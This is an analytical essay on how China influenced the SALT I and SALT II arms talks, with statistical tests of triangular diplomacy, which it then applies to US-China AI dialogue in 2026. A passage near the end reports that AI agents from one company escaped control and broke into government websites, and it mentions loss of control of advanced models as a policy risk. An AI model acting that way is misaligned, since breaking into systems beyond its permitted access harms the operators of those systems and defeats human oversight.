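Even if China accounts for the whole first period, that is less than half of the 177 days between the Geneva meeting and the signing. China's share is probably smaller, since Vance and Dobrynin were also working through real disagreements in those weeks. But a treaty concluded in December might have avoided the later trouble over Iran, so a short delay caused by China could have led to a longer one.

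The evidence therefore strongly suggests that China was not the sole cause of the delay, but Vance's suspicion was reasonable. There is little reason to think that recognition helped, since Soviet leaders offered no important concession in the week after the announcement, when their fear of an American-Chinese alignment should have been greatest.

### How 1971 differed

The United States had no opening to China when the test ban was signed in 1963, which makes the treaty a useful comparison. In July 1971, Nixon announced that he would visit China, and Moscow invited him to a summit within weeks. The Soviets showed no such hurry after Carter announced in December 1978 that the United States would normalize relations with China. Three differences between the Nixon and Carter cases might explain why.

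| | Test ban, July 1963 | SALT I, summer 1971 | SALT II, December 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could Moscow gain by competing with Beijing for Washington? | No, since China was not competing | Yes, since the Americans and Chinese had agreed only on a visit | Less, since recognition was already settled |
| Did American-Chinese ties look like a military alignment? | No, Kennedy was considering action against China | Not yet | Increasingly, especially after the attack on Vietnam |
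| How near was the agreement? | Near, with an Anglo-American proposal almost a year old | An outline, with much of the substance open | Nearly complete |

The first difference is the most convincing. In 1971 Soviet leaders could hope to influence what Nixon brought to Beijing, and Dobrynin asked whether Nixon would visit Moscow first. In December 1978 no Soviet concession on missiles could have undone US recognition of China. Moscow still had something to compete for, because European governments were considering selling arms to China and Washington might later do the same. But signing quickly would have gained Brezhnev less than it might have in 1971.

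Fear of a military alignment is a weaker explanation for the delay. It could have led Soviet leaders either to punish the Americans or to try to win them back. It also fits the dates badly. Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979, when ties between Washington and Beijing looked much more like an alliance than they had in December 1978, and after China had fought Vietnam, a Soviet ally. If alignment mattered, it was probably because Deng's visit and the war briefly embarrassed Soviet leaders.

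SALT II was almost finished by December 1978. Soviet leaders had few large concessions left to make out of fear, so China could affect little except the date. But SALT I was also almost finished when Nixon mined Haiphong in May 1972, and Soviet leaders did not delay it. The summit may explain the difference. Both governments had announced the 1972 summit and Nixon was due in two weeks, so any postponement would have been a public rupture. In December 1978 there was no summit date to cancel, and Gromyko could delay agreement simply by continuing to negotiate.

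These explanations come from comparing very few cases whose outcomes are already known, and a fourth difference would be easy to find. Brezhnev was much sicker in 1979, for example, and relations with the United States had been deteriorating for several years over Africa and human rights. Still, the SALT II delay makes it hard to argue that an American approach to China reliably brought Soviet agreement sooner. At most, the approach in 1971 could have made Soviet leaders act quickly while they still had a chance to influence the result.

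## Other causes of Soviet willingness, and statistical tests of three-way diplomacy

Even without the quarrel with China, the Soviet Union had reasons to limit its missiles around 1972. These reasons cannot explain the exact month of the agreement, but they narrow the range of likely dates and leave less of the timing for the quarrel to explain.

### Equality in missiles

Soviet leaders had refused a freeze in 1964, when they were far behind the United States. According to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, a chapter in a book on the balance of power in Asia, the two sides were roughly equal by about 1968, which made the Soviets more interested in talks. At the rate it was building ICBMs when SALT opened, the Soviet Union would have passed the American total early in 1970.

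Equality therefore made an agreement possible from about 1970. It does not explain why Soviet leaders agreed in 1972 to stop building, since a government that has caught up may prefer to keep building and take the lead.

The date of parity also depends on whether one counts missiles or warheads. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, cites a June 1972 letter from Alexander Haig to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Haig wrote that the 1,710 American missiles allowed under SALT would carry about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 on the Soviet side. The Soviet Union did not begin to deploy missiles with several separately aimed warheads until 1974. If its leaders had been waiting for equality in warheads, they would have signed some years later.

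### Satellites and missile defence

The dispute over inspectors, which had prevented a complete test ban, mattered less by the late 1960s because reconnaissance satellites could photograph missile silos and shipyards. In both 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means" of verification, which included these satellites.

The two governments could have used satellites to verify a freeze on launchers from the late 1960s, so satellites do not explain why they waited until 1972. They do help explain why the freeze left out warheads, since satellites can be used to count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Kieninger describes another reason, a fight in Washington between State Department officials who wanted to ban multiple warheads and opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Smith warned in 1969 that leaving a weapon unrestricted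 would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

Missile defence was also looking like a poor investment. The Soviet system around Moscow was apparently not very effective, and in 1968 the United States began testing multiple warheads that could overwhelm it. The American defence might also grow. From about 1968, therefore, Soviet leaders had good reason to want a treaty on defences, and they formally proposed one in December 1970. But this reason would have led to a treaty on defences alone, probably before 1972. It does not explain why the Soviets also accepted a freeze on offensive missiles.

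### Trade, Europe's borders and the party congress

According to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, the Soviet economy was struggling by the second half of 1970, partly because of the cost of catching up in missiles. This made Soviet leaders more interested in Western trade and in a successful end to SALT, which fits the Politburo's acceptance of the main bargain in February 1971. But the economic trouble lasted for years, so it could explain an agreement in almost any of them. *Pointing to the Emerging Soviet Dead Ends*, a study of NATO's economic analysis from 1971 to 1982, refers to strong evidence of a "painful economic situation" in the Soviet Union.

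The chapter on détente also mentions the poor harvest of 1972 as a reason Soviet leaders were reasonable at the Moscow summit. Most of that harvest came in after the summit, so in May they could have known only about early damage to the crop. The economic motive was also partly connected to China, because the build-up on the Chinese border had added to Soviet military spending.

The Soviet government wanted the West to accept Europe's postwar borders. Since 1967 it had been proposing a vaguely defined European security arrangement, partly to secure East Germany's position. Brandt's treaty with Moscow, signed in August 1970, accepted Germany's territorial losses of 1945. Until the Bundestag approved the treaty in May 1972, Soviet leaders had reason to avoid a break with Washington, but that does not explain why they accepted particular limits on missiles.

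Brezhnev's growing authority may also explain Soviet willingness, and would date it to the spring of 1971. At the party congress that opened on 30 March, he said he wanted better relations with the United States, alongside the usual denunciations of imperialism. In *The Strategic Triangle* (1981), the political scientist Lowell Dittmer noted that Brezhnev also dropped earlier calls to preserve the superiority of Soviet weapons and said that the aim in SALT was "the security of the parties considered equally". Dittmer took later resistance from the Soviet military as a sign that this was more than propaganda.

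The congress cannot have been the reason Brezhnev accepted the bargain, because it closed on 9 April and the Politburo had already agreed to the outline in February. The joint announcement of 20 May does fit the idea that he needed the congress before he could make concessions, but the congress may instead have made it easier for him to defend the bargain in public.

All these conditions were present at once only from about April 1971, when the congress ended, to 17 May 1972, when the Bundestag voted. The two governments announced their main bargain near the start of that period and signed the agreements nine days after its end. These conditions make an agreement in those years much less surprising, even without China. But anyone who knows when the agreements were signed can choose conditions that fit, and a different list would have given different dates.

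The American government also had to be willing. Kieninger argues that the Vietnam War and other Cold War commitments had left the United States without the money for a larger arms race. He quotes the historian Francis Gavin, who wrote that Americans "did not have the stomach" for one. Nixon had little interest in the details. On 6 May 1972, less than three weeks before he signed SALT I, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about it.

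### The dispute over triangular diplomacy

*The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente* lists most of these causes and still puts China first. It argues that neither Communist power could willingly be the "odd man out" while the other improved its relations with the United States. Its main evidence is that on 5 October 1971 the White House announced Kissinger's planned return to Beijing, and a week later it announced the Moscow summit. The chapter calls it hard to see this as anything but cause and effect. But Dobrynin had privately confirmed the summit on 10 August, so the October announcement about Beijing cannot have caused it.

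The chapter makes a better argument about the previous winter. In October 1970 the Romanian leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, visited the United States with a message from Beijing, which the Soviets could take as a sign of a coming thaw. In February 1971, the month in which the Politburo accepted the outline of the SALT bargain, Brezhnev secretly offered China a non-aggression pact, which China rebuffed. Soviet leaders were evidently thinking about China that month. But two months after Ceaușescu's visit they were still proposing a treaty on defences alone, and they changed their position only after Kissinger's offer of 9 January. The proposed pact may also mean that they hoped to deal with the Chinese threat directly, without making concessions to the Americans in return for help.

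Kieninger explains SALT I mainly without reference to China. He begins with Kissinger's testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1972 that each country's power to destroy the other had created "a sort of interdependence for survival". More weapons no longer brought more usable political strength. This testimony is weak evidence against China's importance, because Kissinger was unlikely to tell senators, the month after the summit, that he had used China to frighten Brezhnev into signing. Kieninger's account of American costs and technology is better documented, but it mostly explains why Washington wanted an agreement.

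Other writers doubt that Nixon and Kissinger set out to play one Communist power against the other. *"Playing a Game," Finding a "Lever"* dates talk of doing so among American officials to the spring of 1971. A student essay, E-IR's *Nixon's Opening to China*, uses American policy papers to argue that Nixon mainly wanted long-term stability in Asia. When officials reviewed China policy on 15 May 1969, for example, they worried that an approach to Beijing would damage relations with Moscow.

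Some of the evidence contradicts this view. The same essay reports that on 1 February 1969, less than two weeks after taking office, Nixon told Kissinger to privately plant the idea of a rapprochement with China to worry the Soviets. According to *The Trend toward Soviet-American Détente*, in July 1970 Nixon also indicated to the journalist Howard K. Smith that he thought the Sino-Soviet dispute would make Moscow more manageable. The idea of using China to influence Moscow therefore existed before the spring of 1971, even if nobody had yet turned it into a plan.

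This argument about American motives is little help in explaining SALT, because Soviet leaders could have feared an American-Chinese combination that Nixon never intended, as they did in 1969, or ignored one that he worked hard to suggest.

### Dittmer's strategic triangle

Dittmer modelled how three powers should behave if each cares about the other two. His model requires that each state recognise the strategic importance of all three, and that the relationship between any two depend partly on how each gets on with the third. He described three patterns. In a *ménage à trois*, all three states are on good terms. In a stable marriage, two are on good terms and exclude the third. In a romantic triangle, one state, the pivot, is on good terms with two others that compete for its favour. All three states can also be hostile to one another.

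A simple scoring system shows why the pivot does best. A state gains a point for each good relationship it has and loses a point for each bad one. It also gains a point if the other two states are enemies, since they cannot combine against it, and loses a point if they are friends.

| Pattern | Relationships | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| *Ménage à trois* | All three friendly | 1 for each state |
| Romantic triangle | The pivot is friendly with two states that are hostile to each other | 3 for the pivot, −1 for each of the others |
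| Stable marriage | Two friendly states, both hostile to the third | 1 for each partner, −3 for the outsider |
| General hostility | All three hostile | −1 for each state |

In 1969 the three powers were close to all being hostile to one another. By the summer of 1972 the United States was the pivot, on good terms with both Communist powers while they were still hostile to each other. Its score would have dropped from 3 to 1 if it had fallen out with either of them, or if the two had reconciled.

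The Soviet scores give less support to the standard claim. If the Soviet Union and China remain enemies, making friends with the United States raises the Soviet score by two points, whether the United States and China are enemies (from −1 to 1) or friends (from −3 to −1). Nixon's opening to China would thus have left the Soviet Union worse off without giving it any more reason to come to terms with Washington.

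To show that the opening made the Soviets more willing to settle, one has to add an assumption to the triangle, that the outsider's position is worse than −3 while the other scores stay the same. American hostility would then do the Soviet Union more harm when the United States and China were friends than when they were enemies. Soviet leaders may well have feared this, as Gromyko's warning in June 1969 about pressure from two flanks suggests.

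The pivot may also have to make concessions to keep its position. Dittmer (2014), in *Taiwan, China, and the US Pivot*, pointed out that China was the weakest of the three but could still set conditions, chiefly that Washington abandon Taiwan, because the United States needed it in a coalition against the Soviet Union. Not every pivot wants its two partners to stay hostile to each other. Wu, in *Unintending Pivot*, compared Bismarck's Germany with the United States in the 1990s and found that satisfied powers preferred good relations among all three parties, and that domestic politics rather than strategy decided which partner they favored.

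Dittmer deliberately left out domestic politics and counted only international gains and losses, so his model cannot show whether fear of China mattered more to Brezhnev than the economy or the party congress. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* argues more broadly that analysts who reason from relative power alone neglect ideology and national identity, which helped cause the Sino-Soviet split. Dittmer's second precondition is a more serious problem for SALT. It assumes that every relationship depends on the third country, so the model cannot be used to prove that Soviet policy toward the United States depended on China.

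### Testing for responses to a third country

The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman tested that assumption in *Three-Way Street* (1990). (Joshua Goldstein is not the Goldstein who studied the fighting on Zhenbao.) They examined relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to 1989, using three collections of event data. These data record things one government did or said to another, such as signing a treaty, protesting or clashing at a border, as reported by reputable public sources.

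The Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), a widely used collection, originally covered about 135 countries and drew on more than 70 sources. Its coders place each event on a fifteen-point scale that runs from the voluntary union of two countries to full-scale war. Researchers convert these ratings into weights and add them up for each period. Three countries produce six series because Soviet conduct toward the United States, for example, is counted separately from American conduct toward the Soviet Union.

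Goldstein and Freeman analysed the series with vector autoregression, a method that estimates how far each series depends on its own past and on the past of the others. A much simplified equation for Soviet conduct would be:

Sₜ = a + bSₜ₋₁ + cUₜ₋₁ + dCₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here S is Soviet cooperation toward the United States in month t, U is American cooperation toward the Soviet Union, and C is American cooperation toward China. The constant a is a baseline, and e stands for everything else that affected Soviet conduct that month. The other three numbers correspond to different theories:

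- If b is large, Soviet officials mostly went on doing what they had done the month before.
- If c is positive, they returned American cooperation, which is two-way reciprocity.
- If d is positive, they became more cooperative after the United States was friendly to China, as the standard claim requires. A negative d would mean that American friendliness to China put them off, as Cyrus Vance suspected in December 1978.

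Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers reciprocated cooperation and that their relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". In a later article, *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they also considered whether governments acted on forecasts of one another's behaviour, in which case only surprises would change policy. They concluded that all three behaved according to a fairly stable mixture of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. They found the links among the three relationships "complex" and "asymmetrical", which they considered consistent with a strategic triangle.

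This supports the general idea that third countries mattered, but it gives less support to a rule that friendliness toward one rival brings concessions from the other, because the links differed between pairs of countries. A stable average response would also do little to explain why Soviet leaders hurried after Nixon's announcement in July 1971 and delayed after Carter's in December 1978.

Other statistical work gives further reason for caution. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) applied the same method to 12 pairs of governments or other parties. It found two-way reciprocity in nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict, but significant responses to American actions in only a few cases, including Iraq and the Israelis and Palestinians. Neither kind of response predicted whether cooperation would grow in the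 long run. The Middle Eastern cases involved a superpower and much weaker states, so they may be a poor guide to Moscow and Beijing.

*Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying*, by Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, cites a study by Michael McGinnis and John Williams of how sudden policy reversals and other unexpected events affected Soviet-American rivalry from 1948 to 1978. McGinnis and Williams found that the rivalry was very robust to such shocks. Since their period includes the surprise of July 1971, this is evidence against the idea that the surprise changed Soviet-American relations as a whole, although it could still have affected one summit.

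### Why event data cannot date SALT I

Event data come from public reports, but the important steps in SALT I were secret. In April 1971 newspapers reported the table-tennis team's visit to China and the easing of American trade rules. On 20 May they reported the SALT bargain. Anyone coding these reports would record an American gesture to China followed a month later by Soviet cooperation, which looks like the triangular response that the standard claim describes. But the Politburo had accepted the outline of the bargain in February, before either the visit or the new trade rules, so the data would reverse the order of events.

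The scores also combine many kinds of behaviour, so a concession on submarine missiles would go into the same monthly total as a trade agreement or a hostile speech. Schneider and colleagues pointed out that nobody had convincingly shown whether cooperation on one subject spreads to the rest of a relationship. If it does not, we can infer little about SALT from a general improvement in Soviet conduct.

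Even a real effect could be too small to see in a single case. Suppose, for illustration, that d is 0.1 and an American gesture to China scores 10 points. Soviet cooperation would then rise by one point the next month. If other influences usually move the Soviet score about five points up or down, nobody could detect that one point in August 1971. The effect would be easy to find over 40 years, because with 480 months of data and American conduct toward China varying by about 10 points a month, the standard error of the estimate would be roughly 5 ÷ (10 × √480), or 0.02. Researchers could therefore be confident that Soviet leaders generally responded to American dealings with China without knowing whether they had done so that summer.

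Goldstein and Freeman did look at single events, describing how relations developed after six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's visit to China in February 1972 and Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests in 1985. Schneider and colleagues called this part of the book "somewhat impressionistic" and instead tested whether the level of cooperation shifted after a particular date. They found that Gorbachev's accession to power was largely responsible for the improvement in Soviet-American relations in the 1980s.

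Their method is closer to what the SALT question requires, but they acknowledged that other events at about the same time could produce the same shift. In monthly data, Nixon's announcement and the speeding up of the Berlin talks would both fall in July 1971, so the test could not show which led to the Soviet invitation in August.

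## Third parties and restraint between the United States and China on AI

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI) and open a channel for reporting incidents to each other. American officials have said the talks could help keep powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals, and leaders in both countries have said they want humans to stay in control of it. But the two governments have not agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems become or to slow their development, and no third party seems to be pushing them to do so.

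### Conditions drawn from SALT

China could have influenced SALT I in two ways. Nixon's approach to Beijing could make Soviet leaders fear isolation, and the Chinese bomb gave the superpowers a danger in common. A third party might put either kind of pressure on Washington and Beijing today. The Cold War case suggests four conditions:

- Each leading power fears losing a third state to the other, and that state has not yet made its choice. In July 1971 Soviet leaders could still hope to influence what Nixon took to Beijing.
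- The two powers share a danger from outside that they can reduce together. In 1970 this was a nuclear attack by a third country that might draw them into war.
- An agreement is already close. The outline of SALT I existed before Nixon announced his trip, so Soviet anxiety could hurry a summit without anyone having to invent the terms.
- The limits are worth having even if outsiders refuse them. China signed neither agreement in 1972, but its few missiles could not upset the balance between the superpowers.

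A shared danger or competition for a third state might be enough to start talks. Whether the talks produce limits depends on how close the two sides already are and on what outsiders can do.

One case is weak evidence for these conditions, and China's effect in it was small. A third party with a similar effect might produce only a meeting or a hotline.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little cooperation had followed.

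The two governments named the dialogue and added the incident channel when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI. In both, the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits.

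The American text does not define "incident". Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

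Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. They would also have a direct channel for serious incidents, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he had not said whether the channel was working yet.

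Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said that AI was almost entirely good but needed watching, and that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. He told CNBC that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is the closest the 2026 talks came to a limit, because it rules out one use of AI. But no written statement from the meeting included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders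 agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supported the idea but told VOA that the two countries needed to define which decisions humans must make. Without such a definition, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

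It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate session. Veja reported during the Shenzhen summit that officials still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The two militaries have also been negotiating a more conventional safety measure, a memorandum on preventing accidents, but differences within the US administration have held it up, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

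None of these measures limits AI development. If an American company's AI system broke into a Chinese network by mistake, the US government could use the channel to say that it had not ordered an attack, but the company could go on training a more powerful system. A limit would, for example, cap the computing power used to train a model or forbid the release of a model that failed a safety test. Exchanging test methods might prepare the way for such a rule, but it does not oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

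The closest precedent is the accidents agreement of September 1971, which required the superpowers to warn each other of nuclear accidents but did not limit their arsenals. By then, however, they were already negotiating missile numbers in SALT. The United States and China have announced no comparable negotiation on AI, so they meet the condition of being close to an agreement on warnings and perhaps on some military uses, but not on development.

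### Russia, Europe and the Gulf states

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Russia seems the obvious country to take the role China had during SALT I, but Xi has less reason to worry when Trump calls Putin a friend than Soviet leaders had when Nixon approached Beijing. Soviet leaders feared that approach because they and the Chinese were enemies, whereas Putin and Xi are on good terms.

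Russia also has little to offer either side in AI. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and sanctions bar most of its businesses from trading with the West, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). When Bessent spoke in May of "two AI superpowers", he meant the United States and China. The three leaders' joint declaration dealt with nuclear war, fuel supplies, the United Nations and international courts. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed it as something that would fit on an index card and did not list AI among its subjects.

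Europe matters more to the technology. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips, and both powers want to sell AI to European customers. But American officials have used Europe's position mainly to restrict what China can buy, which doesn't restrain American companies. European leaders were also absent from Shenzhen. They met in Berlin that day to support Ukraine, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, complained about great powers deciding matters without them.

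Europe could play a more modest role by helping to write technical standards. At a conference in Wuzhen in November, Debora Comparin, who co-chairs an international initiative on trust in AI agents, suggested that Chinese and American companies work with European partners on protocols and safeguards. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Her suggestion appeared in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in showing that cooperation is possible. Common protocols would make agents from different companies safer to use together but would not limit the agents' capabilities.

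The Gulf states look most like China in 1971, because the United States and China both want them as partners and they have not fully committed to either. They have the money and energy for large data centres. In July Xi promised closer AI cooperation with the Arab League and several other regional groups (Fortune, 2026).

Rivalry between the United States and China over the Gulf would probably lead them to build more AI. In 1971 Soviet leaders could compete for American favour by agreeing to limit weapons, but a power that wants to win over a Gulf state today has to offer chips, models and data centres. Limiting its own AI industry would make it a less attractive partner.

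Some Chinese commentators claim that pressure of this kind has already worked. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration then sought talks on AI because it feared China was getting ahead. The partnerships may have made Washington keener to talk, but Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start the dialogue. The commentators' explanation therefore puts the cause after the effect, as does the claim that Nixon's July 1971 announcement produced the SALT bargain of that May.

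### Criminals, terrorists and escaped agents

Criminals and terrorists who use AI resemble the third-country attacker that worried Semenov in 1970. They could harm the United States or China, and an attack of uncertain origin might make one country suspect the other. The concern is greatest with openly released models, which anyone can run and alter, and which the company that released them cannot take back once people have copied them.

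This danger is on the agenda. Fudan University, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, listed three risks under consideration for the talks: failure or loss of control of the most advanced models, uncontrolled autonomous weapons, and large attacks by non-state groups using open models. Bessent has also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to such groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that China's account of the September summit said the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

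Cooperation against criminals should be easier than what Semenov proposed, because no government is likely to take offence at a joint effort against terrorists.

Washington and Beijing may still disagree about where the danger comes from. Bessent said after Shenzhen that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead. If American officials blame Chinese companies for supplying the attackers' tools, attacks by third parties become another source of dispute between the two governments.

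Even a successful agreement on misuse might restrict only access to dangerous models. Companies could still build more powerful models if they tested them, kept the dangerous ones private and guarded them against theft. The American company Anthropic did something like this without a treaty when it withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it.

AI agents that escape control are a different problem. Veja reported that agents belonging to the American company OpenAI had broken into an Australian government portal and several US government sites, and that similar reports about other laboratories followed. Because these agents came from companies in one of the two leading countries, the break-ins are more like an accidental missile launch than an attack by a third country. A Chinese official who found such an agent in a government network would want to know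 quickly whether American intelligence had sent it, and an incident channel would be well suited to finding out.

Escaped agents also give the two powers a better reason to limit development than the other possible third parties do. The danger comes from systems their own companies build, and it may grow as those systems become more capable. Each government could reduce it by making its own companies slow down or improve their controls, even if the other did nothing. But a government that acted alone would still worry about falling behind, so a mutual limit would help.

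A serious accident might therefore do more for restraint than any third state. Within nine months of the Cuban crisis of October 1962, the superpowers had set up a hotline and were negotiating the test ban. But an accident could also make agreement harder. If the victim doubted that the damage was accidental, or thought its rival was hiding the cause, each side might decide it needed stronger AI to defend itself.

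### Third parties as a reason to refuse

An outsider can also prevent an agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and Trump wants a replacement that includes China. According to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*, Beijing has little reason to accept limits because China has somewhat more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. In 1972 the superpowers could leave China out because its force was small, but it is now large enough that Washington wants it included.

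Limits on AI could meet this difficulty sooner. Suppose the United States and China froze the computing power that anyone in either country could use to train a single model. If an outsider begins with a share *s* of that ceiling and multiplies its computing power by *g* each year, it reaches the ceiling after ln(1/*s*) ÷ ln(*g*) years. The following figures illustrate the problem and are not forecasts for any country:

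| Outsider's starting level | Years to reach the ceiling if it doubles each year | Years if it quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the ceiling | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 5% of the ceiling | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 20% of the ceiling | 2.3 | 1.2 |

In five of these six cases, the outsider would reach the ceiling before the end of a five-year freeze like the Interim Agreement. Better training methods would shorten the time further, because they get more from the same computing power. But outsiders need chips to grow this fast, so the two powers might preserve a freeze for longer by restricting chip sales to everyone else, though other countries would resent it.

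The United States now restricts chip exports to third countries to slow China, and this has added to the friction between the two leading powers. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using the chips in data centres there, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met and that Beijing threatened countermeasures.

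Courting other countries could also harden a rival's position, as American recognition of China may have done during the SALT II talks in December 1978. *Pyongyang’s Beijing pivot* (2026), an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes both powers as collecting bargaining chips before the Miami summit. Two days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the leaders of the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) met in Manila and launched AI initiatives. North Korea's leader has since arranged a state visit to China. Xi still spoke in Shenzhen of working with the United States on AI risks, so the Quad meeting did not visibly set the talks back, but there is no sign that it led to any concession.

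The two governments also disagree about how much say outsiders should have. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If Beijing made a limit conditional on a worldwide arrangement, Washington would have a reason to refuse it.

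### Whether arms control is a good model

Some people have fairly compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline, but the hotline limited no weapons, and SALT did not open until six years later. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), from the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Washington and Beijing should get into the habit of talking before a crisis. SALT gives this argument some support. Kissinger and Dobrynin had been meeting for almost two years when Kissinger offered the bargain of January 1971, and Dobrynin knew him well enough to judge how far he could be pushed.

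AI may have nothing as easy to verify as a missile silo. Satellites can detect large data centres, but not what the computers inside are doing. Companies can also rent computing power abroad over the internet, so the data centres in a country are a poor measure of what its companies can train. Inspectors or devices attached to the chips might solve these problems, but the United States and the Soviet Union avoided intrusive inspection in 1963 and 1972, and distrust between Washington and Beijing makes it difficult now.

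AI also differs from missiles because limiting it could cost companies revenue, while a government that builds fewer missiles saves money. AI companies sell what they build and compete hard on price. Global Times reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged $3.96 per million tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) of output from one of its better models, while Anthropic charged $20 for its flagship. A company that stopped improving its models could lose customers within months. A limit that bound both countries would keep American and Chinese companies from losing customers to each other, but those customers could still switch to a competitor in a third country.

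It is also hard to say who is ahead. The leading American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of its closest Chinese competitor in March 2026, according to ratings from Stanford University's AI Index reported by Global Times. Yet Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in making chips. Chinese leaders might therefore see a freeze on computing power as a way to make their disadvantage permanent, much as Soviet leaders saw the missile freeze that the Americans proposed in 1964.
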